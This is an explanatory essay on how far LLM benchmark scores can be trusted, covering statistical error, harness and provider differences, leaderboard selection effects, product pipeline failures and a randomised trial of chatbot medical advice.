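The standard-error formula is unreliable on small benchmarks. If a model gets all 30 items right, the formula gives a standard error of zero, but a model that can solve only 90% of such items would get a perfect score about 4% of the time. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows that the usual error bars are generally much too narrow on benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred items. It recommends alternatives, including Bayesian methods, which start with a range of plausible values for the model's true success rate and narrow it as results come in.

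Related questions make scores less precise, even on large benchmarks. If ten questions concern one passage, a model that misreads it may get all ten wrong, so the ten provide less information than ten unrelated questions would. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found that accounting for shared passages tripled the standard error, from 0.44 to 1.34.

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, studied arithmetic problems made by filling templates with different details. When 100 problems came from 100 templates, a small model's score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points from one draw of problems to the next. When they came from 10 templates, the figure was 9.2 points. A standard formula from survey research describes the effect. If a benchmark takes m items from each source, and results on items from the same source have a correlation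 of ρ, the standard error grows by a factor of

√(1 + (m − 1)ρ).

SWE-bench Verified takes its 500 tasks from 12 projects, an average of about 42 each. Based on Qiu's results, ρ is only about 0.034, so tasks from one project are much less alike than problems from one template. But with 42 tasks per project, the standard error would still grow by a factor of about 1.5, from 1.8 points to 2.8. The larger figure is the relevant one for a buyer who wants to know how a model will do on other projects. It is probably too low, because some projects supply far more tasks than others.

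### One model, several scores

Two testers can run the same model on the same benchmark and get different scores because they set up the test differently. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* compares four common programs for running GPQA-Diamond. Each uses different wording for the instructions, and their default temperatures range from 0 to 1. When Epoch AI tried different prompts and temperatures on OpenAI's gpt-oss, average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. With 198 questions, the difference was not statistically significant, and repeated runs with the same prompt and temperature varied about as much.

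The harness usually matters more than the wording of the prompt. The Center for AI Safety ran three OpenAI models, all at an extra-high reasoning setting, on the 731 public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro. It ran each model once in a plain harness with only a command line and once in Codex, OpenAI's coding product.

| Model | Plain harness | Codex | OpenAI's published score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 50.5% | 54.7% | 57.7% |
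| GPT-5.4-mini | 38.3% | 50.7% | 54.4% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 37.4% | 52.1% | 52.4% |

GPT-5.4-mini gained 12.4 points from the change of harness, far more than luck would explain. The choice of scores can also change which company appears to be ahead. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 56.7% in the plain harness, 6.2 points ahead of GPT-5.4, but GPT-5.4 was 4.3 points ahead in the two companies' own published figures.

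Other tests have found smaller effects. *A coding agent's harness can triple its cost* (Dickson, 2026) reports a Shandong University study of five models in three harnesses on nearly 500 tasks. The simplest and most elaborate harnesses had equivalent success rates, to within five points, though the third did worse. Changing the harness altered the result on 13% of the 45 hardest tasks, but so did rerunning the same setup. *Harness or Model?* (Arjmandi, 2026) compared two harnesses each for Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 80 private tasks and found average differences of only 1.25 points. With so few tasks, however, the interval for Opus ran from −10 to +7.5 points, so a difference as large as GPT-5.4's in the table could have gone undetected. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Golev, 2026) has the same problem, with only 50 tasks. It found gaps between harnesses of 0 to 8 points, of which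 only the largest was significant, but the amount of text the model processed per solved task differed by up to 40 times.

Stronger models may depend less on the harness, which would explain some of the disagreement. *Smart models probably don't need their own harness* (micjm, 2026) examines results that the software company Ramp published for models in their makers' harnesses and in a generic one. GPT-6 Luna scored 52.4% in its maker's harness and 42.6% in the generic one, while the much stronger Claude Fable 5.2 scored 73.4% and 73.0%. But strength isn't the whole explanation. GPT-6.1 Terra and Muse Wonder rank almost equally on a general index of ability, yet GPT-6.1 Terra lost 9.8 points in the generic harness and Muse Wonder lost 0.8.

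Reasoning effort is another setting that may not be clear from a headline score. Many models let the user choose how much they reason before answering, and more reasoning generally costs more and takes longer. A score at the highest setting is therefore poor evidence about a product that runs the same model at a lower one. The user's choice can also fail to reach the model. Epoch AI found that this happened when it accessed gpt-oss on Amazon's service through an intermediary, and the model performed the same at all three effort levels.

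Allowing more attempts can raise a score enormously. If a model solves an item with probability p on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If an item counts as solved when any attempt succeeds, a model with a 50% chance on every item would score 50% with one attempt and about 94% with four. A model that always solves half the items and never solves the others would score 50% both times. The score after several attempts is useful to a customer who can tell which attempt succeeded, for example by running tests, but a customer who receives a single answer needs the one-attempt score.

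Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports that changing only the computing resources available to an agent could move scores by more than the few points that often separate the top models. A program may run out of memory or time before the agent has finished, and the grader then counts a failure. The company that serves the model can also affect scores. Epoch AI found that some services cut answers short or returned nothing, and it scored those as failures too. The scores Epoch AI measured on SWE-bench Verified improved significantly in February 2026 after it upgraded its harness, test environments and limits on text.

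Epoch AI suggests using one standard harness to compare models, and using the leading products to find out the most that current AI can do. A buyer who has already chosen a product should look for a score from that product at the settings the buyer will use.

### When the top scores bunch together

On a saturated benchmark, where the top scores are all close to the maximum, a better model can score only slightly higher. Claude Opus 5 failed only four of the 642 tasks in the repaired SWE-Bench Pro. A model that solved every task would beat it on just those four, and four tosses of a fair coin all land the same way one time in eight. So on a single run, even a perfect score would not be a statistically significant improvement.

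Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, tried to measure how common saturation is. For each of 60 text benchmarks, they compared the best score, s₁, with the fifth best, s₅:

R = (s₁ − s₅)/SE, S = exp(−R²).

Here SE is the standard error of the difference. The index S is close to 1 when the gap is small relative to SE, and close to 0 when the gap is relatively large. S was at least 0.7, the paper's threshold for a high value, for 29 of the 60 benchmarks.

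That count depends heavily on how they calculate the error. To stop a few huge benchmarks from dominating the results, they replace the number of items with its square root, so a 500-item benchmark counts as having about 22. Suppose the best model on it scores 80% and the fifth best 74%. Their method gives S = 0.80, which is high saturation. With all 500 items in the formula, S is 0.006, which is very low. When they compared the two methods, only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same one of five categories, although their order from least to most saturated changed little. The study is therefore better evidence about which benchmarks are more saturated than about how many are saturated.

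Age and size were the most consistent predictors of saturation. About 43% of benchmarks less than two years old were saturated, compared with about 55% of those more than five years old, although this trend was not significant by itself. Larger benchmarks were less saturated, partly because of how the index is calculated. More items give a smaller standard error, which lowers S for the same gap.

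Private benchmarks were about as saturated as public ones, and Akhtar and colleagues conclude that secrecy alone doesn't prevent saturation for long. The sample had only four private benchmarks, too few to show that the rates are equal, but the conclusion is plausible. Secrecy makes the answers harder to memorise, but it doesn't stop models from improving or developers from training them on the same kind of task.

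Saturation may mean that the best models have mastered the task. A buyer who needs only that task can choose on price or speed. If the buyer needs something harder, the usual solution is a harder test. Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests command-line work, removed saturated tasks and adjusted the time, processing power and memory allowed for the rest.

Removing easy tasks from a benchmark makes the differences between models look larger without adding any evidence about them. Suppose model A solves 95 of 100 tasks and model B solves 90, and the benchmark's makers drop 80 tasks that both solve. A now has 15 of 20 and B has 10 of 20, so a 5-point lead has become a 25-point lead, though the models still disagree on the same tasks. Finding out whether A is better would require new, harder tasks.

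### The best of ten

A company can also get a high score by testing several versions of a model and publishing only the best result. Suppose it tests ten equally good versions, and their scores have independent, normally distributed errors. The probability that one error is less than z standard errors above zero is Φ(z), so the probability that all ten are is Φ(z)^10. This equals one half when Φ(z) = 0.5^(1/10) = 0.933, so z = 1.5. The best score will therefore typically be about 1.5 standard errors too high, even though that version is no better than the other nine.

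With a standard error of 1.8 points, that is a gain of about 2.7 points. The gain is somewhat smaller if all ten versions are tested on the same items, because their scores then differ only through randomness between runs. It would be about 2.3 points with the 1.5-point run-to-run deviation that Bjarnason and colleagues found on SWE-bench Verified.

The best-known dispute over this practice concerns Chatbot Arena, a website where people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. A statistical method turns the votes into ratings, and a model with a 100-point lead over another wins about 64% of the votes between them. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some companies had tested many versions in private and published the score of only one. Meta tested 27 before it released Llama 4. According to the paper's conference version, the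 one public model that followed those tests entered the leaderboard in second place.

Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a small model to see how much luck could affect its score. One copy scored 1069 and the other 1052, and four models from other developers ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* correctly points out that the two copies' confidence intervals overlap, so the 17-point gap is ordinary noise. But a company that publishes the best of many scores benefits from this noise. The copies' intervals of about ±21 points imply a standard error of about 11, so the best of ten identical copies would score about 16 points too high. A model with a lead that size wins only about 52% of the votes, so the gain in rank may be much more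 noticeable than any difference users see.

LMArena, which runs the site, has a stronger case about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues give a gain of about 100 points from testing ten versions in one passage and about 50 points from testing 20 in another. Both figures come from simulations, and LMArena objects that the spread between the simulated versions was arbitrary. It estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, and says the bias fades as new votes come in after release. If a developer tested more than ten versions at once, LMArena has promised to label the model's score "provisional" until the model has 2,000 new votes. LMArena also says that every developer may test privately and that its policy has been public since March 2024.

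New votes can correct for luck, but the programmer Simon Willison was disappointed that LMArena's first replies didn't address the incentive to submit dozens of models and quietly discard the low scores. LMArena later answered that choosing the best version is good, because any substantial gain must come from a better model. That argument holds only if the version that wins the most votes is also the best for other purposes.

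Goodhart's law is usually put as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Votes may be a fair sign of quality while developers are just trying to build good models. Once developers select and train models to win votes, they may also learn what pleases voters on that site without making the models more useful elsewhere. Singh and colleagues tested this by training a model with different amounts of Arena data. As the data's share of the training mix rose from 0% to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a separate test built to resemble the Arena, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. LMArena replies that ArenaHard uses only 500 fixed prompts and a model judge instead of human voters, so the result doesn't show how much a model would gain on the Arena itself. Both sides have an interest in the outcome, since LMArena runs the leaderboard and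 several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on it.

### Why rankings may survive

Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, accepts that benchmarks encourage gaming and that scores often don't carry over to the real world. He calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning" (quoted in Quanta Magazine). He defends them on the grounds that they have been much better at ranking models than at measuring how good each one is.

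Image recognition offers strong evidence that model rankings carry over from one dataset to another. CIFAR-10 consists of tiny, pixelated pictures in ten categories, such as frogs and trucks, yet popular models rank in largely the same order on it as on ImageNet. Researchers then built a dataset called ImageNot from noisy web images, making it as unlike ImageNet as possible except in size. They trained the main models of the ImageNet era on it from scratch, and the models finished in the same order. The accuracy figures, however, did not carry over, even between similar datasets.

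A benchmark can rank models correctly even when their scores are wrong, if its faults affect all the models about equally. For instance, correcting the answers in *Humanity's Last Exam* raised models' scores but barely changed their order. This is a good reason not to dismiss a large, consistent lead just because the benchmark is imperfect. But ranking first doesn't show that a model is good enough for a particular job.

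Hardt thinks rankings are less dependable for language models. The image models in these comparisons were all trained on the same data, but developers of language models choose their own training data, so a weaker model may rank higher because it was trained more on tasks like those in the test. He also expects grading to get harder as models surpass the people who check their answers.

Language models are also tested on many different tasks, and combining the results into one ranking raises the same problems as combining votes in an election. Suppose a leaderboard orders models by their average rank on three tasks. Model A beats B on the first two tasks, and B beats A on the third. The organisers then add two weaker models, C and D, which rank below both A and B on the first two tasks but between B and A on the third. A's average rank worsens from 1.33 to 2 while B's stays at 1.67, so B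 moves ahead of A even though neither model's results have changed.

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, before | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.33 |
| B, before | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.67 |
| A, after | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2.00 |
| B, after | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.67 |

B has overtaken A, although neither model has changed. Hardt says the more varied the tasks, the more sensitive a combined ranking becomes to irrelevant changes like this. Averaging the scores instead of the ranks avoids this reversal, but gives more weight to tasks with widely spread scores.

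### Combining benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index uses a different method, which *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* sets out, to place models and benchmarks on a single scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by researchers at Epoch AI, estimates the ability of each model and the difficulty of each benchmark together. In the simplest version of this approach, a model of ability C on a benchmark of difficulty D has an expected score of

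1/(1 + e^(−(C − D))).

Suppose model A scores 95% on an easy benchmark and 30% on a hard one. By this formula, its ability is 2.94 units above the easy benchmark's difficulty and 0.85 units below the hard one's, so the two difficulties are 3.79 units apart. Model B takes only the hard benchmark and scores 50%, which puts it 0.85 units above A. The formula predicts that B would score about 98% on the easy benchmark. B's 20-point lead on the hard benchmark therefore corresponds to a 3-point lead on the easy one, which might be too small to distinguish from noise.

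An old model that took only the easy test can go on the same scale, even though it has no test in common with B. Linking benchmarks this way lets researchers follow progress over years, even after the early tests have become saturated and no longer separate the best models. Using many benchmarks also reduces the influence of luck on any one of them. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), the Epoch index covers coding, mathematics, agent tasks, knowledge and writing, and sets its scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

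Errors in the scores carry over into the links between tests. If A had memorised part of the easy benchmark and would otherwise have scored 85%, the true distance between the two tests would be 2.58 units instead of 3.79. Using 3.79 would make the old model appear too far behind B, although neither had seen any answers. Differences in harness or reasoning effort can cause the same kind of error. A single scale also hides differences between abilities, so a model that ranks high overall may still be worse than its rivals at the job a buyer needs it to do.

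Some indices are simple averages. Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology* gives equal weight to three tests with 132, 66 and 124 tasks, and makes three attempts at each task. If an agent scored about 60% on all three tests and each attempt were marked right or wrong, one attempt per task would give the index a standard error of about 2.9 points. Three attempts would reduce that to about 2.1 under Miller's assumptions about difficulty. The index is about as precise as a single benchmark of a few hundred items, and a third of its score depends on 66 tasks.

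The choice of components can matter more than this error. Replacing SWE-Bench Pro with DeepSWE put OpenAI's Codex ahead of Claude Code in an earlier version of the index. Artificial Analysis publishes each component's score alongside the average, so a buyer who mainly wants bugs fixed can ignore the test of answering questions about code.

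## What does a product contain that a model benchmark leaves out?

Even when a model's lead on a benchmark is real, its users get the model only as part of a product. Faults in the product's other parts can spoil a correct answer.

Suppose an online shop has built an assistant to handle refunds. A customer bought a kettle and a toaster as a set for $56, 20% off their list prices of $40 and $30. Twenty days later, the customer writes that the kettle leaks and asks to return it but keep the toaster. The shop accepts returns for 30 days and refunds what the customer paid for the item, so the correct refund is $32. An O'Reilly article on AI product quality cites partial refunds on bundled items as an example of a request that a support assistant may handle badly and that its makers may discover only after launch.

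### One refund, stage by stage

The assistant starts by combining the customer's message with the shop's standing instructions. If those instructions still give an old return period of 14 days, a model that follows them perfectly will refuse the refund.

A search program then looks for the refund policy among the shop's documents. It may find last year's version, under which customers had to return the whole set. The model can read that document correctly and still give the wrong answer. A benchmark that supplies the right document with every question would not reveal this problem.

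Next, the model calculates what the shop owes. A model score describes this stage better than any other, but the shop may be running the model with less reasoning than the testers allowed. The model might then miss the discount and offer $40.

The assistant sends the refund to a payment tool. Suppose the payment goes through but the confirmation gets lost. A tool that automatically retries will pay the customer twice.

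The shop's safety filter checks the reply for medical advice before the customer sees it. This customer mentioned that the leaking kettle had scalded somebody, so the filter deletes the whole reply, including the instructions for sending the kettle back.

If the reply gets through, the interface has to present it. The return label might appear as an image with no text description, so a blind customer's screen reader cannot read it.

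Finally, the customer decides what to do next. If nobody explains that the transfer takes several days, a customer who reads "refund issued" and finds no money in the bank the next morning may phone the shop. The shop then has to pay someone to answer the call, even though the refund was correct.

### Multiplying the stages

Suppose retrieval finds the right policy for 90% of requests, the model handles 92% correctly when it has the right policy, and the payment tool works 97% of the time. If the failures are independent and the other stages never fail, the share of requests that succeed is

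0.90 × 0.92 × 0.97 = 0.803,

or about 80%. O'Reilly's example of a support assistant handles 5,000 conversations a day, at which volume even a 95% success rate leaves 250 failures. The table applies the same volume to the refund assistant.

| | Retrieval | Model | Tool | Whole assistant | Failures per 5,000 requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As built | 90% | 92% | 97% | 80.3% | 984 |
| Better model | 90% | 96% | 97% | 83.8% | 810 |
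| Better retrieval | 97% | 92% | 97% | 86.6% | 672 |
| Perfect model | 90% | 100% | 97% | 87.3% | 635 |

Improving retrieval to 97% helps almost as much as replacing the model with a perfect one, mainly because retrieval has more room to improve. An extra percentage point of retrieval adds 0.89 points to the total and an extra point from the model adds 0.87, so a shop that could buy either for the same price would have little reason to prefer one.

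In practice, the stages may not fail independently. If no request ever suffers more than one failure, the failures add up to 10 + 8 + 3 = 21%, and the assistant succeeds 79% of the time. At the other extreme, the model and the tool fail only on requests where retrieval has already failed, and the assistant succeeds 90% of the time. Raising the model's success rate to 96% would then gain nothing, because every additional request it got right would still have the wrong policy. Real assistants may be closer to this second case, since an unusual request such as a partial refund is harder to search for and to reason about.

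A good model can also correct an earlier stage. Suppose that when retrieval fails, the model notices half the time that the policy is out of date and searches again, and the second search succeeds 90% of the time. Retrieval then effectively works for

0.90 + 0.10 × 0.5 × 0.90 = 0.945

of requests, and the whole assistant succeeds 84% of the time with the model still at 92%. That is as large a gain as raising the model to 96%. With both improvements the assistant reaches 88%, slightly more than it would with a perfect model that never questioned the policy. A benchmark that always supplies the right document would miss this skill completely.

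### When Claude got worse

In August and early September 2025, three faults in the systems that run Anthropic's Claude models made the models' answers worse. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reports that some requests went to the wrong servers, some replies contained odd characters or broken code, and the system chose lower-quality responses more often than it should have. In the worst hour, the faults affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025).

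How badly the faults affected customers depended on where they bought access. On Google's Vertex AI, which also sells Claude, the faults affected fewer than 0.0004% of requests, according to a summary of Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025). The 16% figure is an hourly peak, so the two figures are not directly comparable, but the gap is far too wide to be explained by that difference in measurement.

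Users noticed the decline before Anthropic's tests detected it. Willison quotes Anthropic as saying that its evaluations missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. This ability to recover, which can save a refund after a bad search, can also make a fault harder to find. Anthropic's privacy rules slowed the investigation by limiting when engineers could read users' conversations.

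A second episode, in spring 2026, separates the product from the model more cleanly. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints about its coding product to three changes:

- On March 4, it lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium, because long waits were making the program appear frozen. Most users kept the new default, and Anthropic reversed the change on April 7 after they complained.
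- On March 26, it tried to save users money by clearing the model's old reasoning when they returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug cleared it again on every later turn, so the model kept forgetting why it had made its earlier choices. Anthropic fixed this on April 10.
- On April 16, it added an instruction limiting the model to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in most final replies. Weeks of testing had found no harm, but a broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop on one evaluation. Anthropic removed the line on April 20.

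None of these changes affected the API, which other companies' programs use to access the model. A tester who ran a benchmark through the API that April would have found nothing wrong. At the time, Fortune (2026) reported, an AI executive at the chipmaker AMD was calling Claude Code "unusable for complex engineering tasks". That complaint is not a measurement, and Anthropic's tests of medium effort had found only a slight loss of intelligence on most tasks. But the session bug had passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test and use by Anthropic's own staff. It appeared only in sessions that somebody had left and come back to, so a benchmark that starts every task afresh would miss it.

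A service can also fail to answer. For 37 minutes on June 16, 2026, about 10% of requests to all of Anthropic's Sonnet and Opus models failed, according to Anthropic's incident page *Elevated errors across many models* (2026). If failures were independent, a refund that needed five calls to the model would have had a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of finishing without an error, and retrying each failed call once would have raised that to 95%. But calls made seconds apart during an outage are likely to fail together.

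### One model from fifteen providers

When a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers set by training, any company with suitable computers can offer the model as a service. These services differ even though customers see the same model name. A provider may store the weights less precisely to save memory, limit the length of replies or introduce a bug. *Ventor-QTest* (2026) adds that the name is only the provider's claim, since the service may be running an older version or a cheaper substitute.

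Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1* (2026) compares 103 such services for six models. The firm runs each model on its own machines, following the developer's recommendations. It then tests that reference copy and every provider's service on using tools, answering hard science questions and finding information in long documents. A service's index is its average result as a percentage of the reference copy's.

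Of the 103 services, 24 scored significantly below the reference. If all the services were really equal to the reference, chance alone would put only two or three significantly below it, using 95% confidence intervals. The spread varied greatly by model. All 22 services for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash matched the reference, whereas those for GLM-5.3 ranged from 67.2% to 99.3%.

Limits on reply length lowered scores much more than imprecise weights did. For GLM-5.3 Flash, all three services that stored the weights in a very compact format matched the reference. But one provider of GLM-5.3 cut off replies at 16,384 tokens, the word fragments in which models write, often before the model had finished reasoning. Its version scored 7.6% on the science questions, compared with 63.6% for the reference.

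Two services offering another model, Muse Spark Open, did well on science and long documents but sent booking references to tools as numbers when the tools expected text. That mistake could make the refund assistant fail, because a program that treats the order reference "00417" as a number will look for order 417.

The next table shows five of the 15 services in Artificial Analysis' *gpt-oss-120b (High) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis*. All five offer the same OpenAI model at the same reasoning setting. Cost and time are averages per task in the firm's general intelligence index.

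| Provider | Cost per task | Minutes per task | Accuracy, as % of reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cerebras | $0.76 | 0.9 | 92% |
| Crusoe | $0.12 | 4.9 | 100% |
| Google Vertex | $0.21 | 6.3 | 78% |
| CoreWeave | $0.07 | 11.0 | 100% |
| DeepInfra | $0.09 | 86.0 | 98% |

A benchmark score for gpt-oss-120b would be the same whichever provider a buyer chose, but the slowest service here takes almost a hundred times as long as the fastest. These measurements go out of date because a provider can change its settings at any time.

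### Which service is best?

No service in that table is best for everyone. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, treat the choice of provider as minimising a weighted sum of delay, cost and risk, with weights that depend on the task. A simpler version shows how this works. Let v be the value to the user of one minute's waiting, in dollars. The total cost of a task is then

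price + v × minutes.

If a minute of the user's time is worth v dollars, Crusoe costs 0.12 + 4.9v dollars and Cerebras costs 0.76 + 0.9v, so they are equal when v is $0.16. Among all 15 providers, Cerebras is the best choice for anyone whose time is worth more than 16 cents a minute. CoreWeave is best below about 0.8 cents, which might suit a company that processes documents overnight, and Crusoe is best in between. This comparison ignores accuracy, and Cerebras's lower score could easily reverse the choice if a wrong answer does the user much more harm than a few minutes' delay.

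Some requirements do not belong in a weighted sum. Li and colleagues first exclude any provider that cannot accept a request of the necessary length or format, however cheap it is. A shop might treat accessibility the same way, since a low price does not help a customer who cannot use the refund page. Using data from AI Ping, a service they work on, Li and colleagues estimate that choosing among providers could cut the cost of one Qwen model by 37.8% compared with buying from its developer. They compared price and speed but not the quality of the answers, so some of that saving might come from worse service.

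Software engineers have long treated quality as a collection of properties. The 2023 edition of ISO/IEC 25010, an international standard for software, lists nine:

- functional suitability, which includes giving correct results
- performance efficiency, which includes response time
- compatibility with other systems
- interaction capability, or how well people can use the product
- reliability
- security
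- maintainability
- flexibility
- safety

A companion standard, ISO/IEC 25059, adapts this approach to AI systems. It adds properties such as transparency, users' control over the system, and "intervenability", which is whether an operator can step in before the system does harm. Most model benchmarks measure only correctness, which is one part of the first property on the list. The standards do not weight the properties, and no single weighting would suit every product. O'Reilly points out that even "helpful" means different things in different products. A helpful support assistant is brief and passes difficult cases to a person at the right time, while a helpful legal assistant is thorough and explains the nuances.

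An average score doesn't show how consistent a model is. Microsoft argues that developers will find it easier to build on a model that steadily scores 75% than on one that swings between 60% and 90%, even though their averages are equal. Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026) gave models 161 questions about scientific images three times each. Many models solved similar numbers of questions at least once, but the top scorers were much more likely to be right all three times. If the refund assistant is inconsistent, two customers with the same leaking kettle could get different answers.

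Products with similar benchmark scores can differ in cost. Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) reports almost identical scores for three coding products on the firm's Coding Agent Index.

| Model and product | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Neon in Antigravity | 59 | $6.86 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code | 58 | $12.61 |
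| Claude Fable 5.2 in Claude Code | 58 | $15.47 |

The one-point lead is well within the index's margin of error, but Neon costs about half as much as either Claude model. Price lists alone are a poor guide to such differences because models use different numbers of tokens to do the same work. Neon's price per token is 25% lower than the standard price of its predecessor, Gemini 4 Carbon, but Neon used about 15% more tokens on the firm's general index, so the cost per task fell by only about 17%.

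Whether Neon is the better purchase depends on how long its code takes to check. Neon saves $5.75 compared with Opus, but if a programmer's time costs $60 an hour, six extra minutes of checking would cancel that saving. The index does not measure checking time, so a company would have to measure it with its own staff.

The highest-scoring model may not be for sale. When Artificial Analysis updated its general index in June 2026, Claude Fable 5 led by four points but was unavailable.

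### Would a good enough model make the rest unimportant?

All these problems might fade as models improve. A capable enough model could spot an outdated policy, check whether a payment had gone through before trying again, and write a clear reply in any interface. Some evidence supports this view, such as Ramp's finding that Claude Fable 5.2 did almost as well in a generic harness as in its maker's own.

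Better models remove many failures. They make fewer mistakes in calculating a discount or interpreting an awkward policy, and they should cope better with a customer who switches between English and Spanish or raises three problems in one message. A better model can also correct some mistakes made at other stages, such as a bad search. Where it does, the table's figure of 87.3% for a perfect model is too low.

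Anthropic's investigation of a session bug in Claude Code suggests that both the model and the code it can see matter. The company later asked two models to review the code change that had caused the bug. Opus 4.7 found the bug and the older Opus 4.6 did not, so a more capable model might have prevented it. But Opus 4.7 found it when Anthropic supplied the other code repositories needed to understand the change, and Anthropic then gave its review tool access to more repositories.

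Even a very capable model cannot make up for a fact it has no way to learn. Suppose the shop shortens its return period from 30 days to 14 on Monday, but nobody updates the policy document. A customer who asks for a refund 20 days after a purchase should get one on Sunday but be refused on Monday. The model receives the same message and the same document on both days, so it cannot work out which answer is right. A careful model could ask a member of staff, but only if the shop has given it a way to ask and somebody is there to answer.

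Other failures depend on things outside the model. A better model still cannot answer during an outage or continue reasoning after the provider cuts off its reply. It may even follow an outdated instruction more reliably than a weaker model would.

A defender of the objection could reply that a very capable model would fix the search program, replace the payment tool and redesign the refund page itself. Models already write a great deal of software, so this is a serious possibility, and it would remove many of the faults described here. The rebuilt product's quality would still depend on what access the shop gave the model and whether anyone had told it the current policy. The shop may also have good reasons to withhold some powers. If it requires a manager to approve refunds above $200, a customer who asks for $300 on a Sunday may have to wait until Monday, however good the model is.

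## Do scores predict results with real users and real work?

The shop could estimate its refund assistant's success rate by multiplying the figures for each stage, but it would have to watch customers use the product to learn the true rate. Researchers have run such tests with members of the public seeking medical advice, and with programmers, consultants and translators doing their jobs.

People use benchmark scores to support three claims: that AI is becoming more useful over time, that one model is better than another for a particular job, and that a product will succeed at a particular rate. The evidence is fairly good for progress over time, mixed for choosing a model, and poor for forecasting a success rate.

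### The Oxford trial of medical advice

Language models now get close to full marks on medical licensing exams. Bean, Payne and colleagues ran a randomised trial at Oxford with 1,298 adults in the UK to find out how much this helps the public. They published it in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026 as *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student who suddenly gets a very severe headache at the cinema, and agreed on the best response to each, on a five-step scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors then listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms.

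Participants imagined themselves as the patient, chose a response and named the conditions they had considered. Three groups each had a chatbot running GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A control group could use whatever they normally would at home, and most used a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Each group produced 600 answers.

When the researchers gave the models the full text of the scenarios, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the best response 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the best response less than 44.2% of the time. The control group chose the best response about as often as the chatbot users, but its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high. If a third of the chatbot users named one, about 47% of the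 control group did.

The right answer got lost at two points, as the next table shows. The middle figure is an average over the three models.

| Stage | Cases with a relevant condition |
|---|---|
| The model reads the whole scenario | 94.9% |
| The model mentions one in conversation with a participant | about 69% |
| The participant names one in the final answer | under 34.5% |

The first loss happened because participants often didn't tell the model enough. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the participant's first message left out necessary information, and further symptoms came up later in only seven of those. One person given the gallstones scenario never told the model where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. In another scenario, about a bleed around the brain, two participants told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity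 to light, but only one said that the headache had started suddenly, which a doctor would normally ask about. GPT-4o told that participant to get emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

The second loss was larger, since at most about half of the people whose chatbot had mentioned a relevant condition then named one. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were relevant. Participants listed an average of 1.33, of which 38.7% were relevant, so they were only slightly better than chance at picking out the good suggestions.

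The scoring makes this second loss look worse than it was. An answer counted as correct if it included any relevant condition, with no penalty for wrong ones, so a participant who copied down every condition the chatbot mentioned would have scored about 69%. A long list is less useful than a good decision to someone deciding whether to call an ambulance. But the results for choosing what to do don't have this scoring problem, and the chatbots didn't measurably help there either.

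During the trial, the service that supplied the models also sometimes timed out before they replied, so the researchers had to replace 98 participants. The published results therefore leave out a kind of failure that users of a real product would have experienced.

### Exam questions and simulated patients

Bean and colleagues then checked whether exam questions would have predicted these results. They selected 236 questions about the conditions in their scenarios from MedQA, a widely used benchmark of licensing-exam questions. The models mostly reached the pass mark of 60%, but a model's accuracy on the questions about a condition was largely unrelated to how well people did with that model on the matching scenario. In several cases, the model scored above 80% on the questions while fewer than 20% of its users got the scenario right.

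That gap is stronger evidence than the missing correlation. Some conditions had very few questions, including only six for tinnitus. A score of 80% on six questions has a standard error of about 16 points, which could hide a real relationship. The researchers were also comparing medical conditions, not models. Their result suggests that exam scores don't predict which conditions users will have trouble with, but three models are too few to show whether people would do better with a higher-scoring one.

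Simulated patients were a more promising substitute because they hold a conversation. The researchers had GPT-4o play a patient in a given scenario and consult one of the three models before answering the same two questions. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and chose the best response 57.3% of the time, much better than people did.

The simulated users also poorly predicted which scenarios real people would find difficult. When GPT-4o's simulated users scored 10 points higher on one scenario than on another at choosing a response, its real users scored only about 3 points higher. For naming conditions, simulated and real scores were unrelated. The simulated users also varied much less than real people did. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated users chose the best response or none did.

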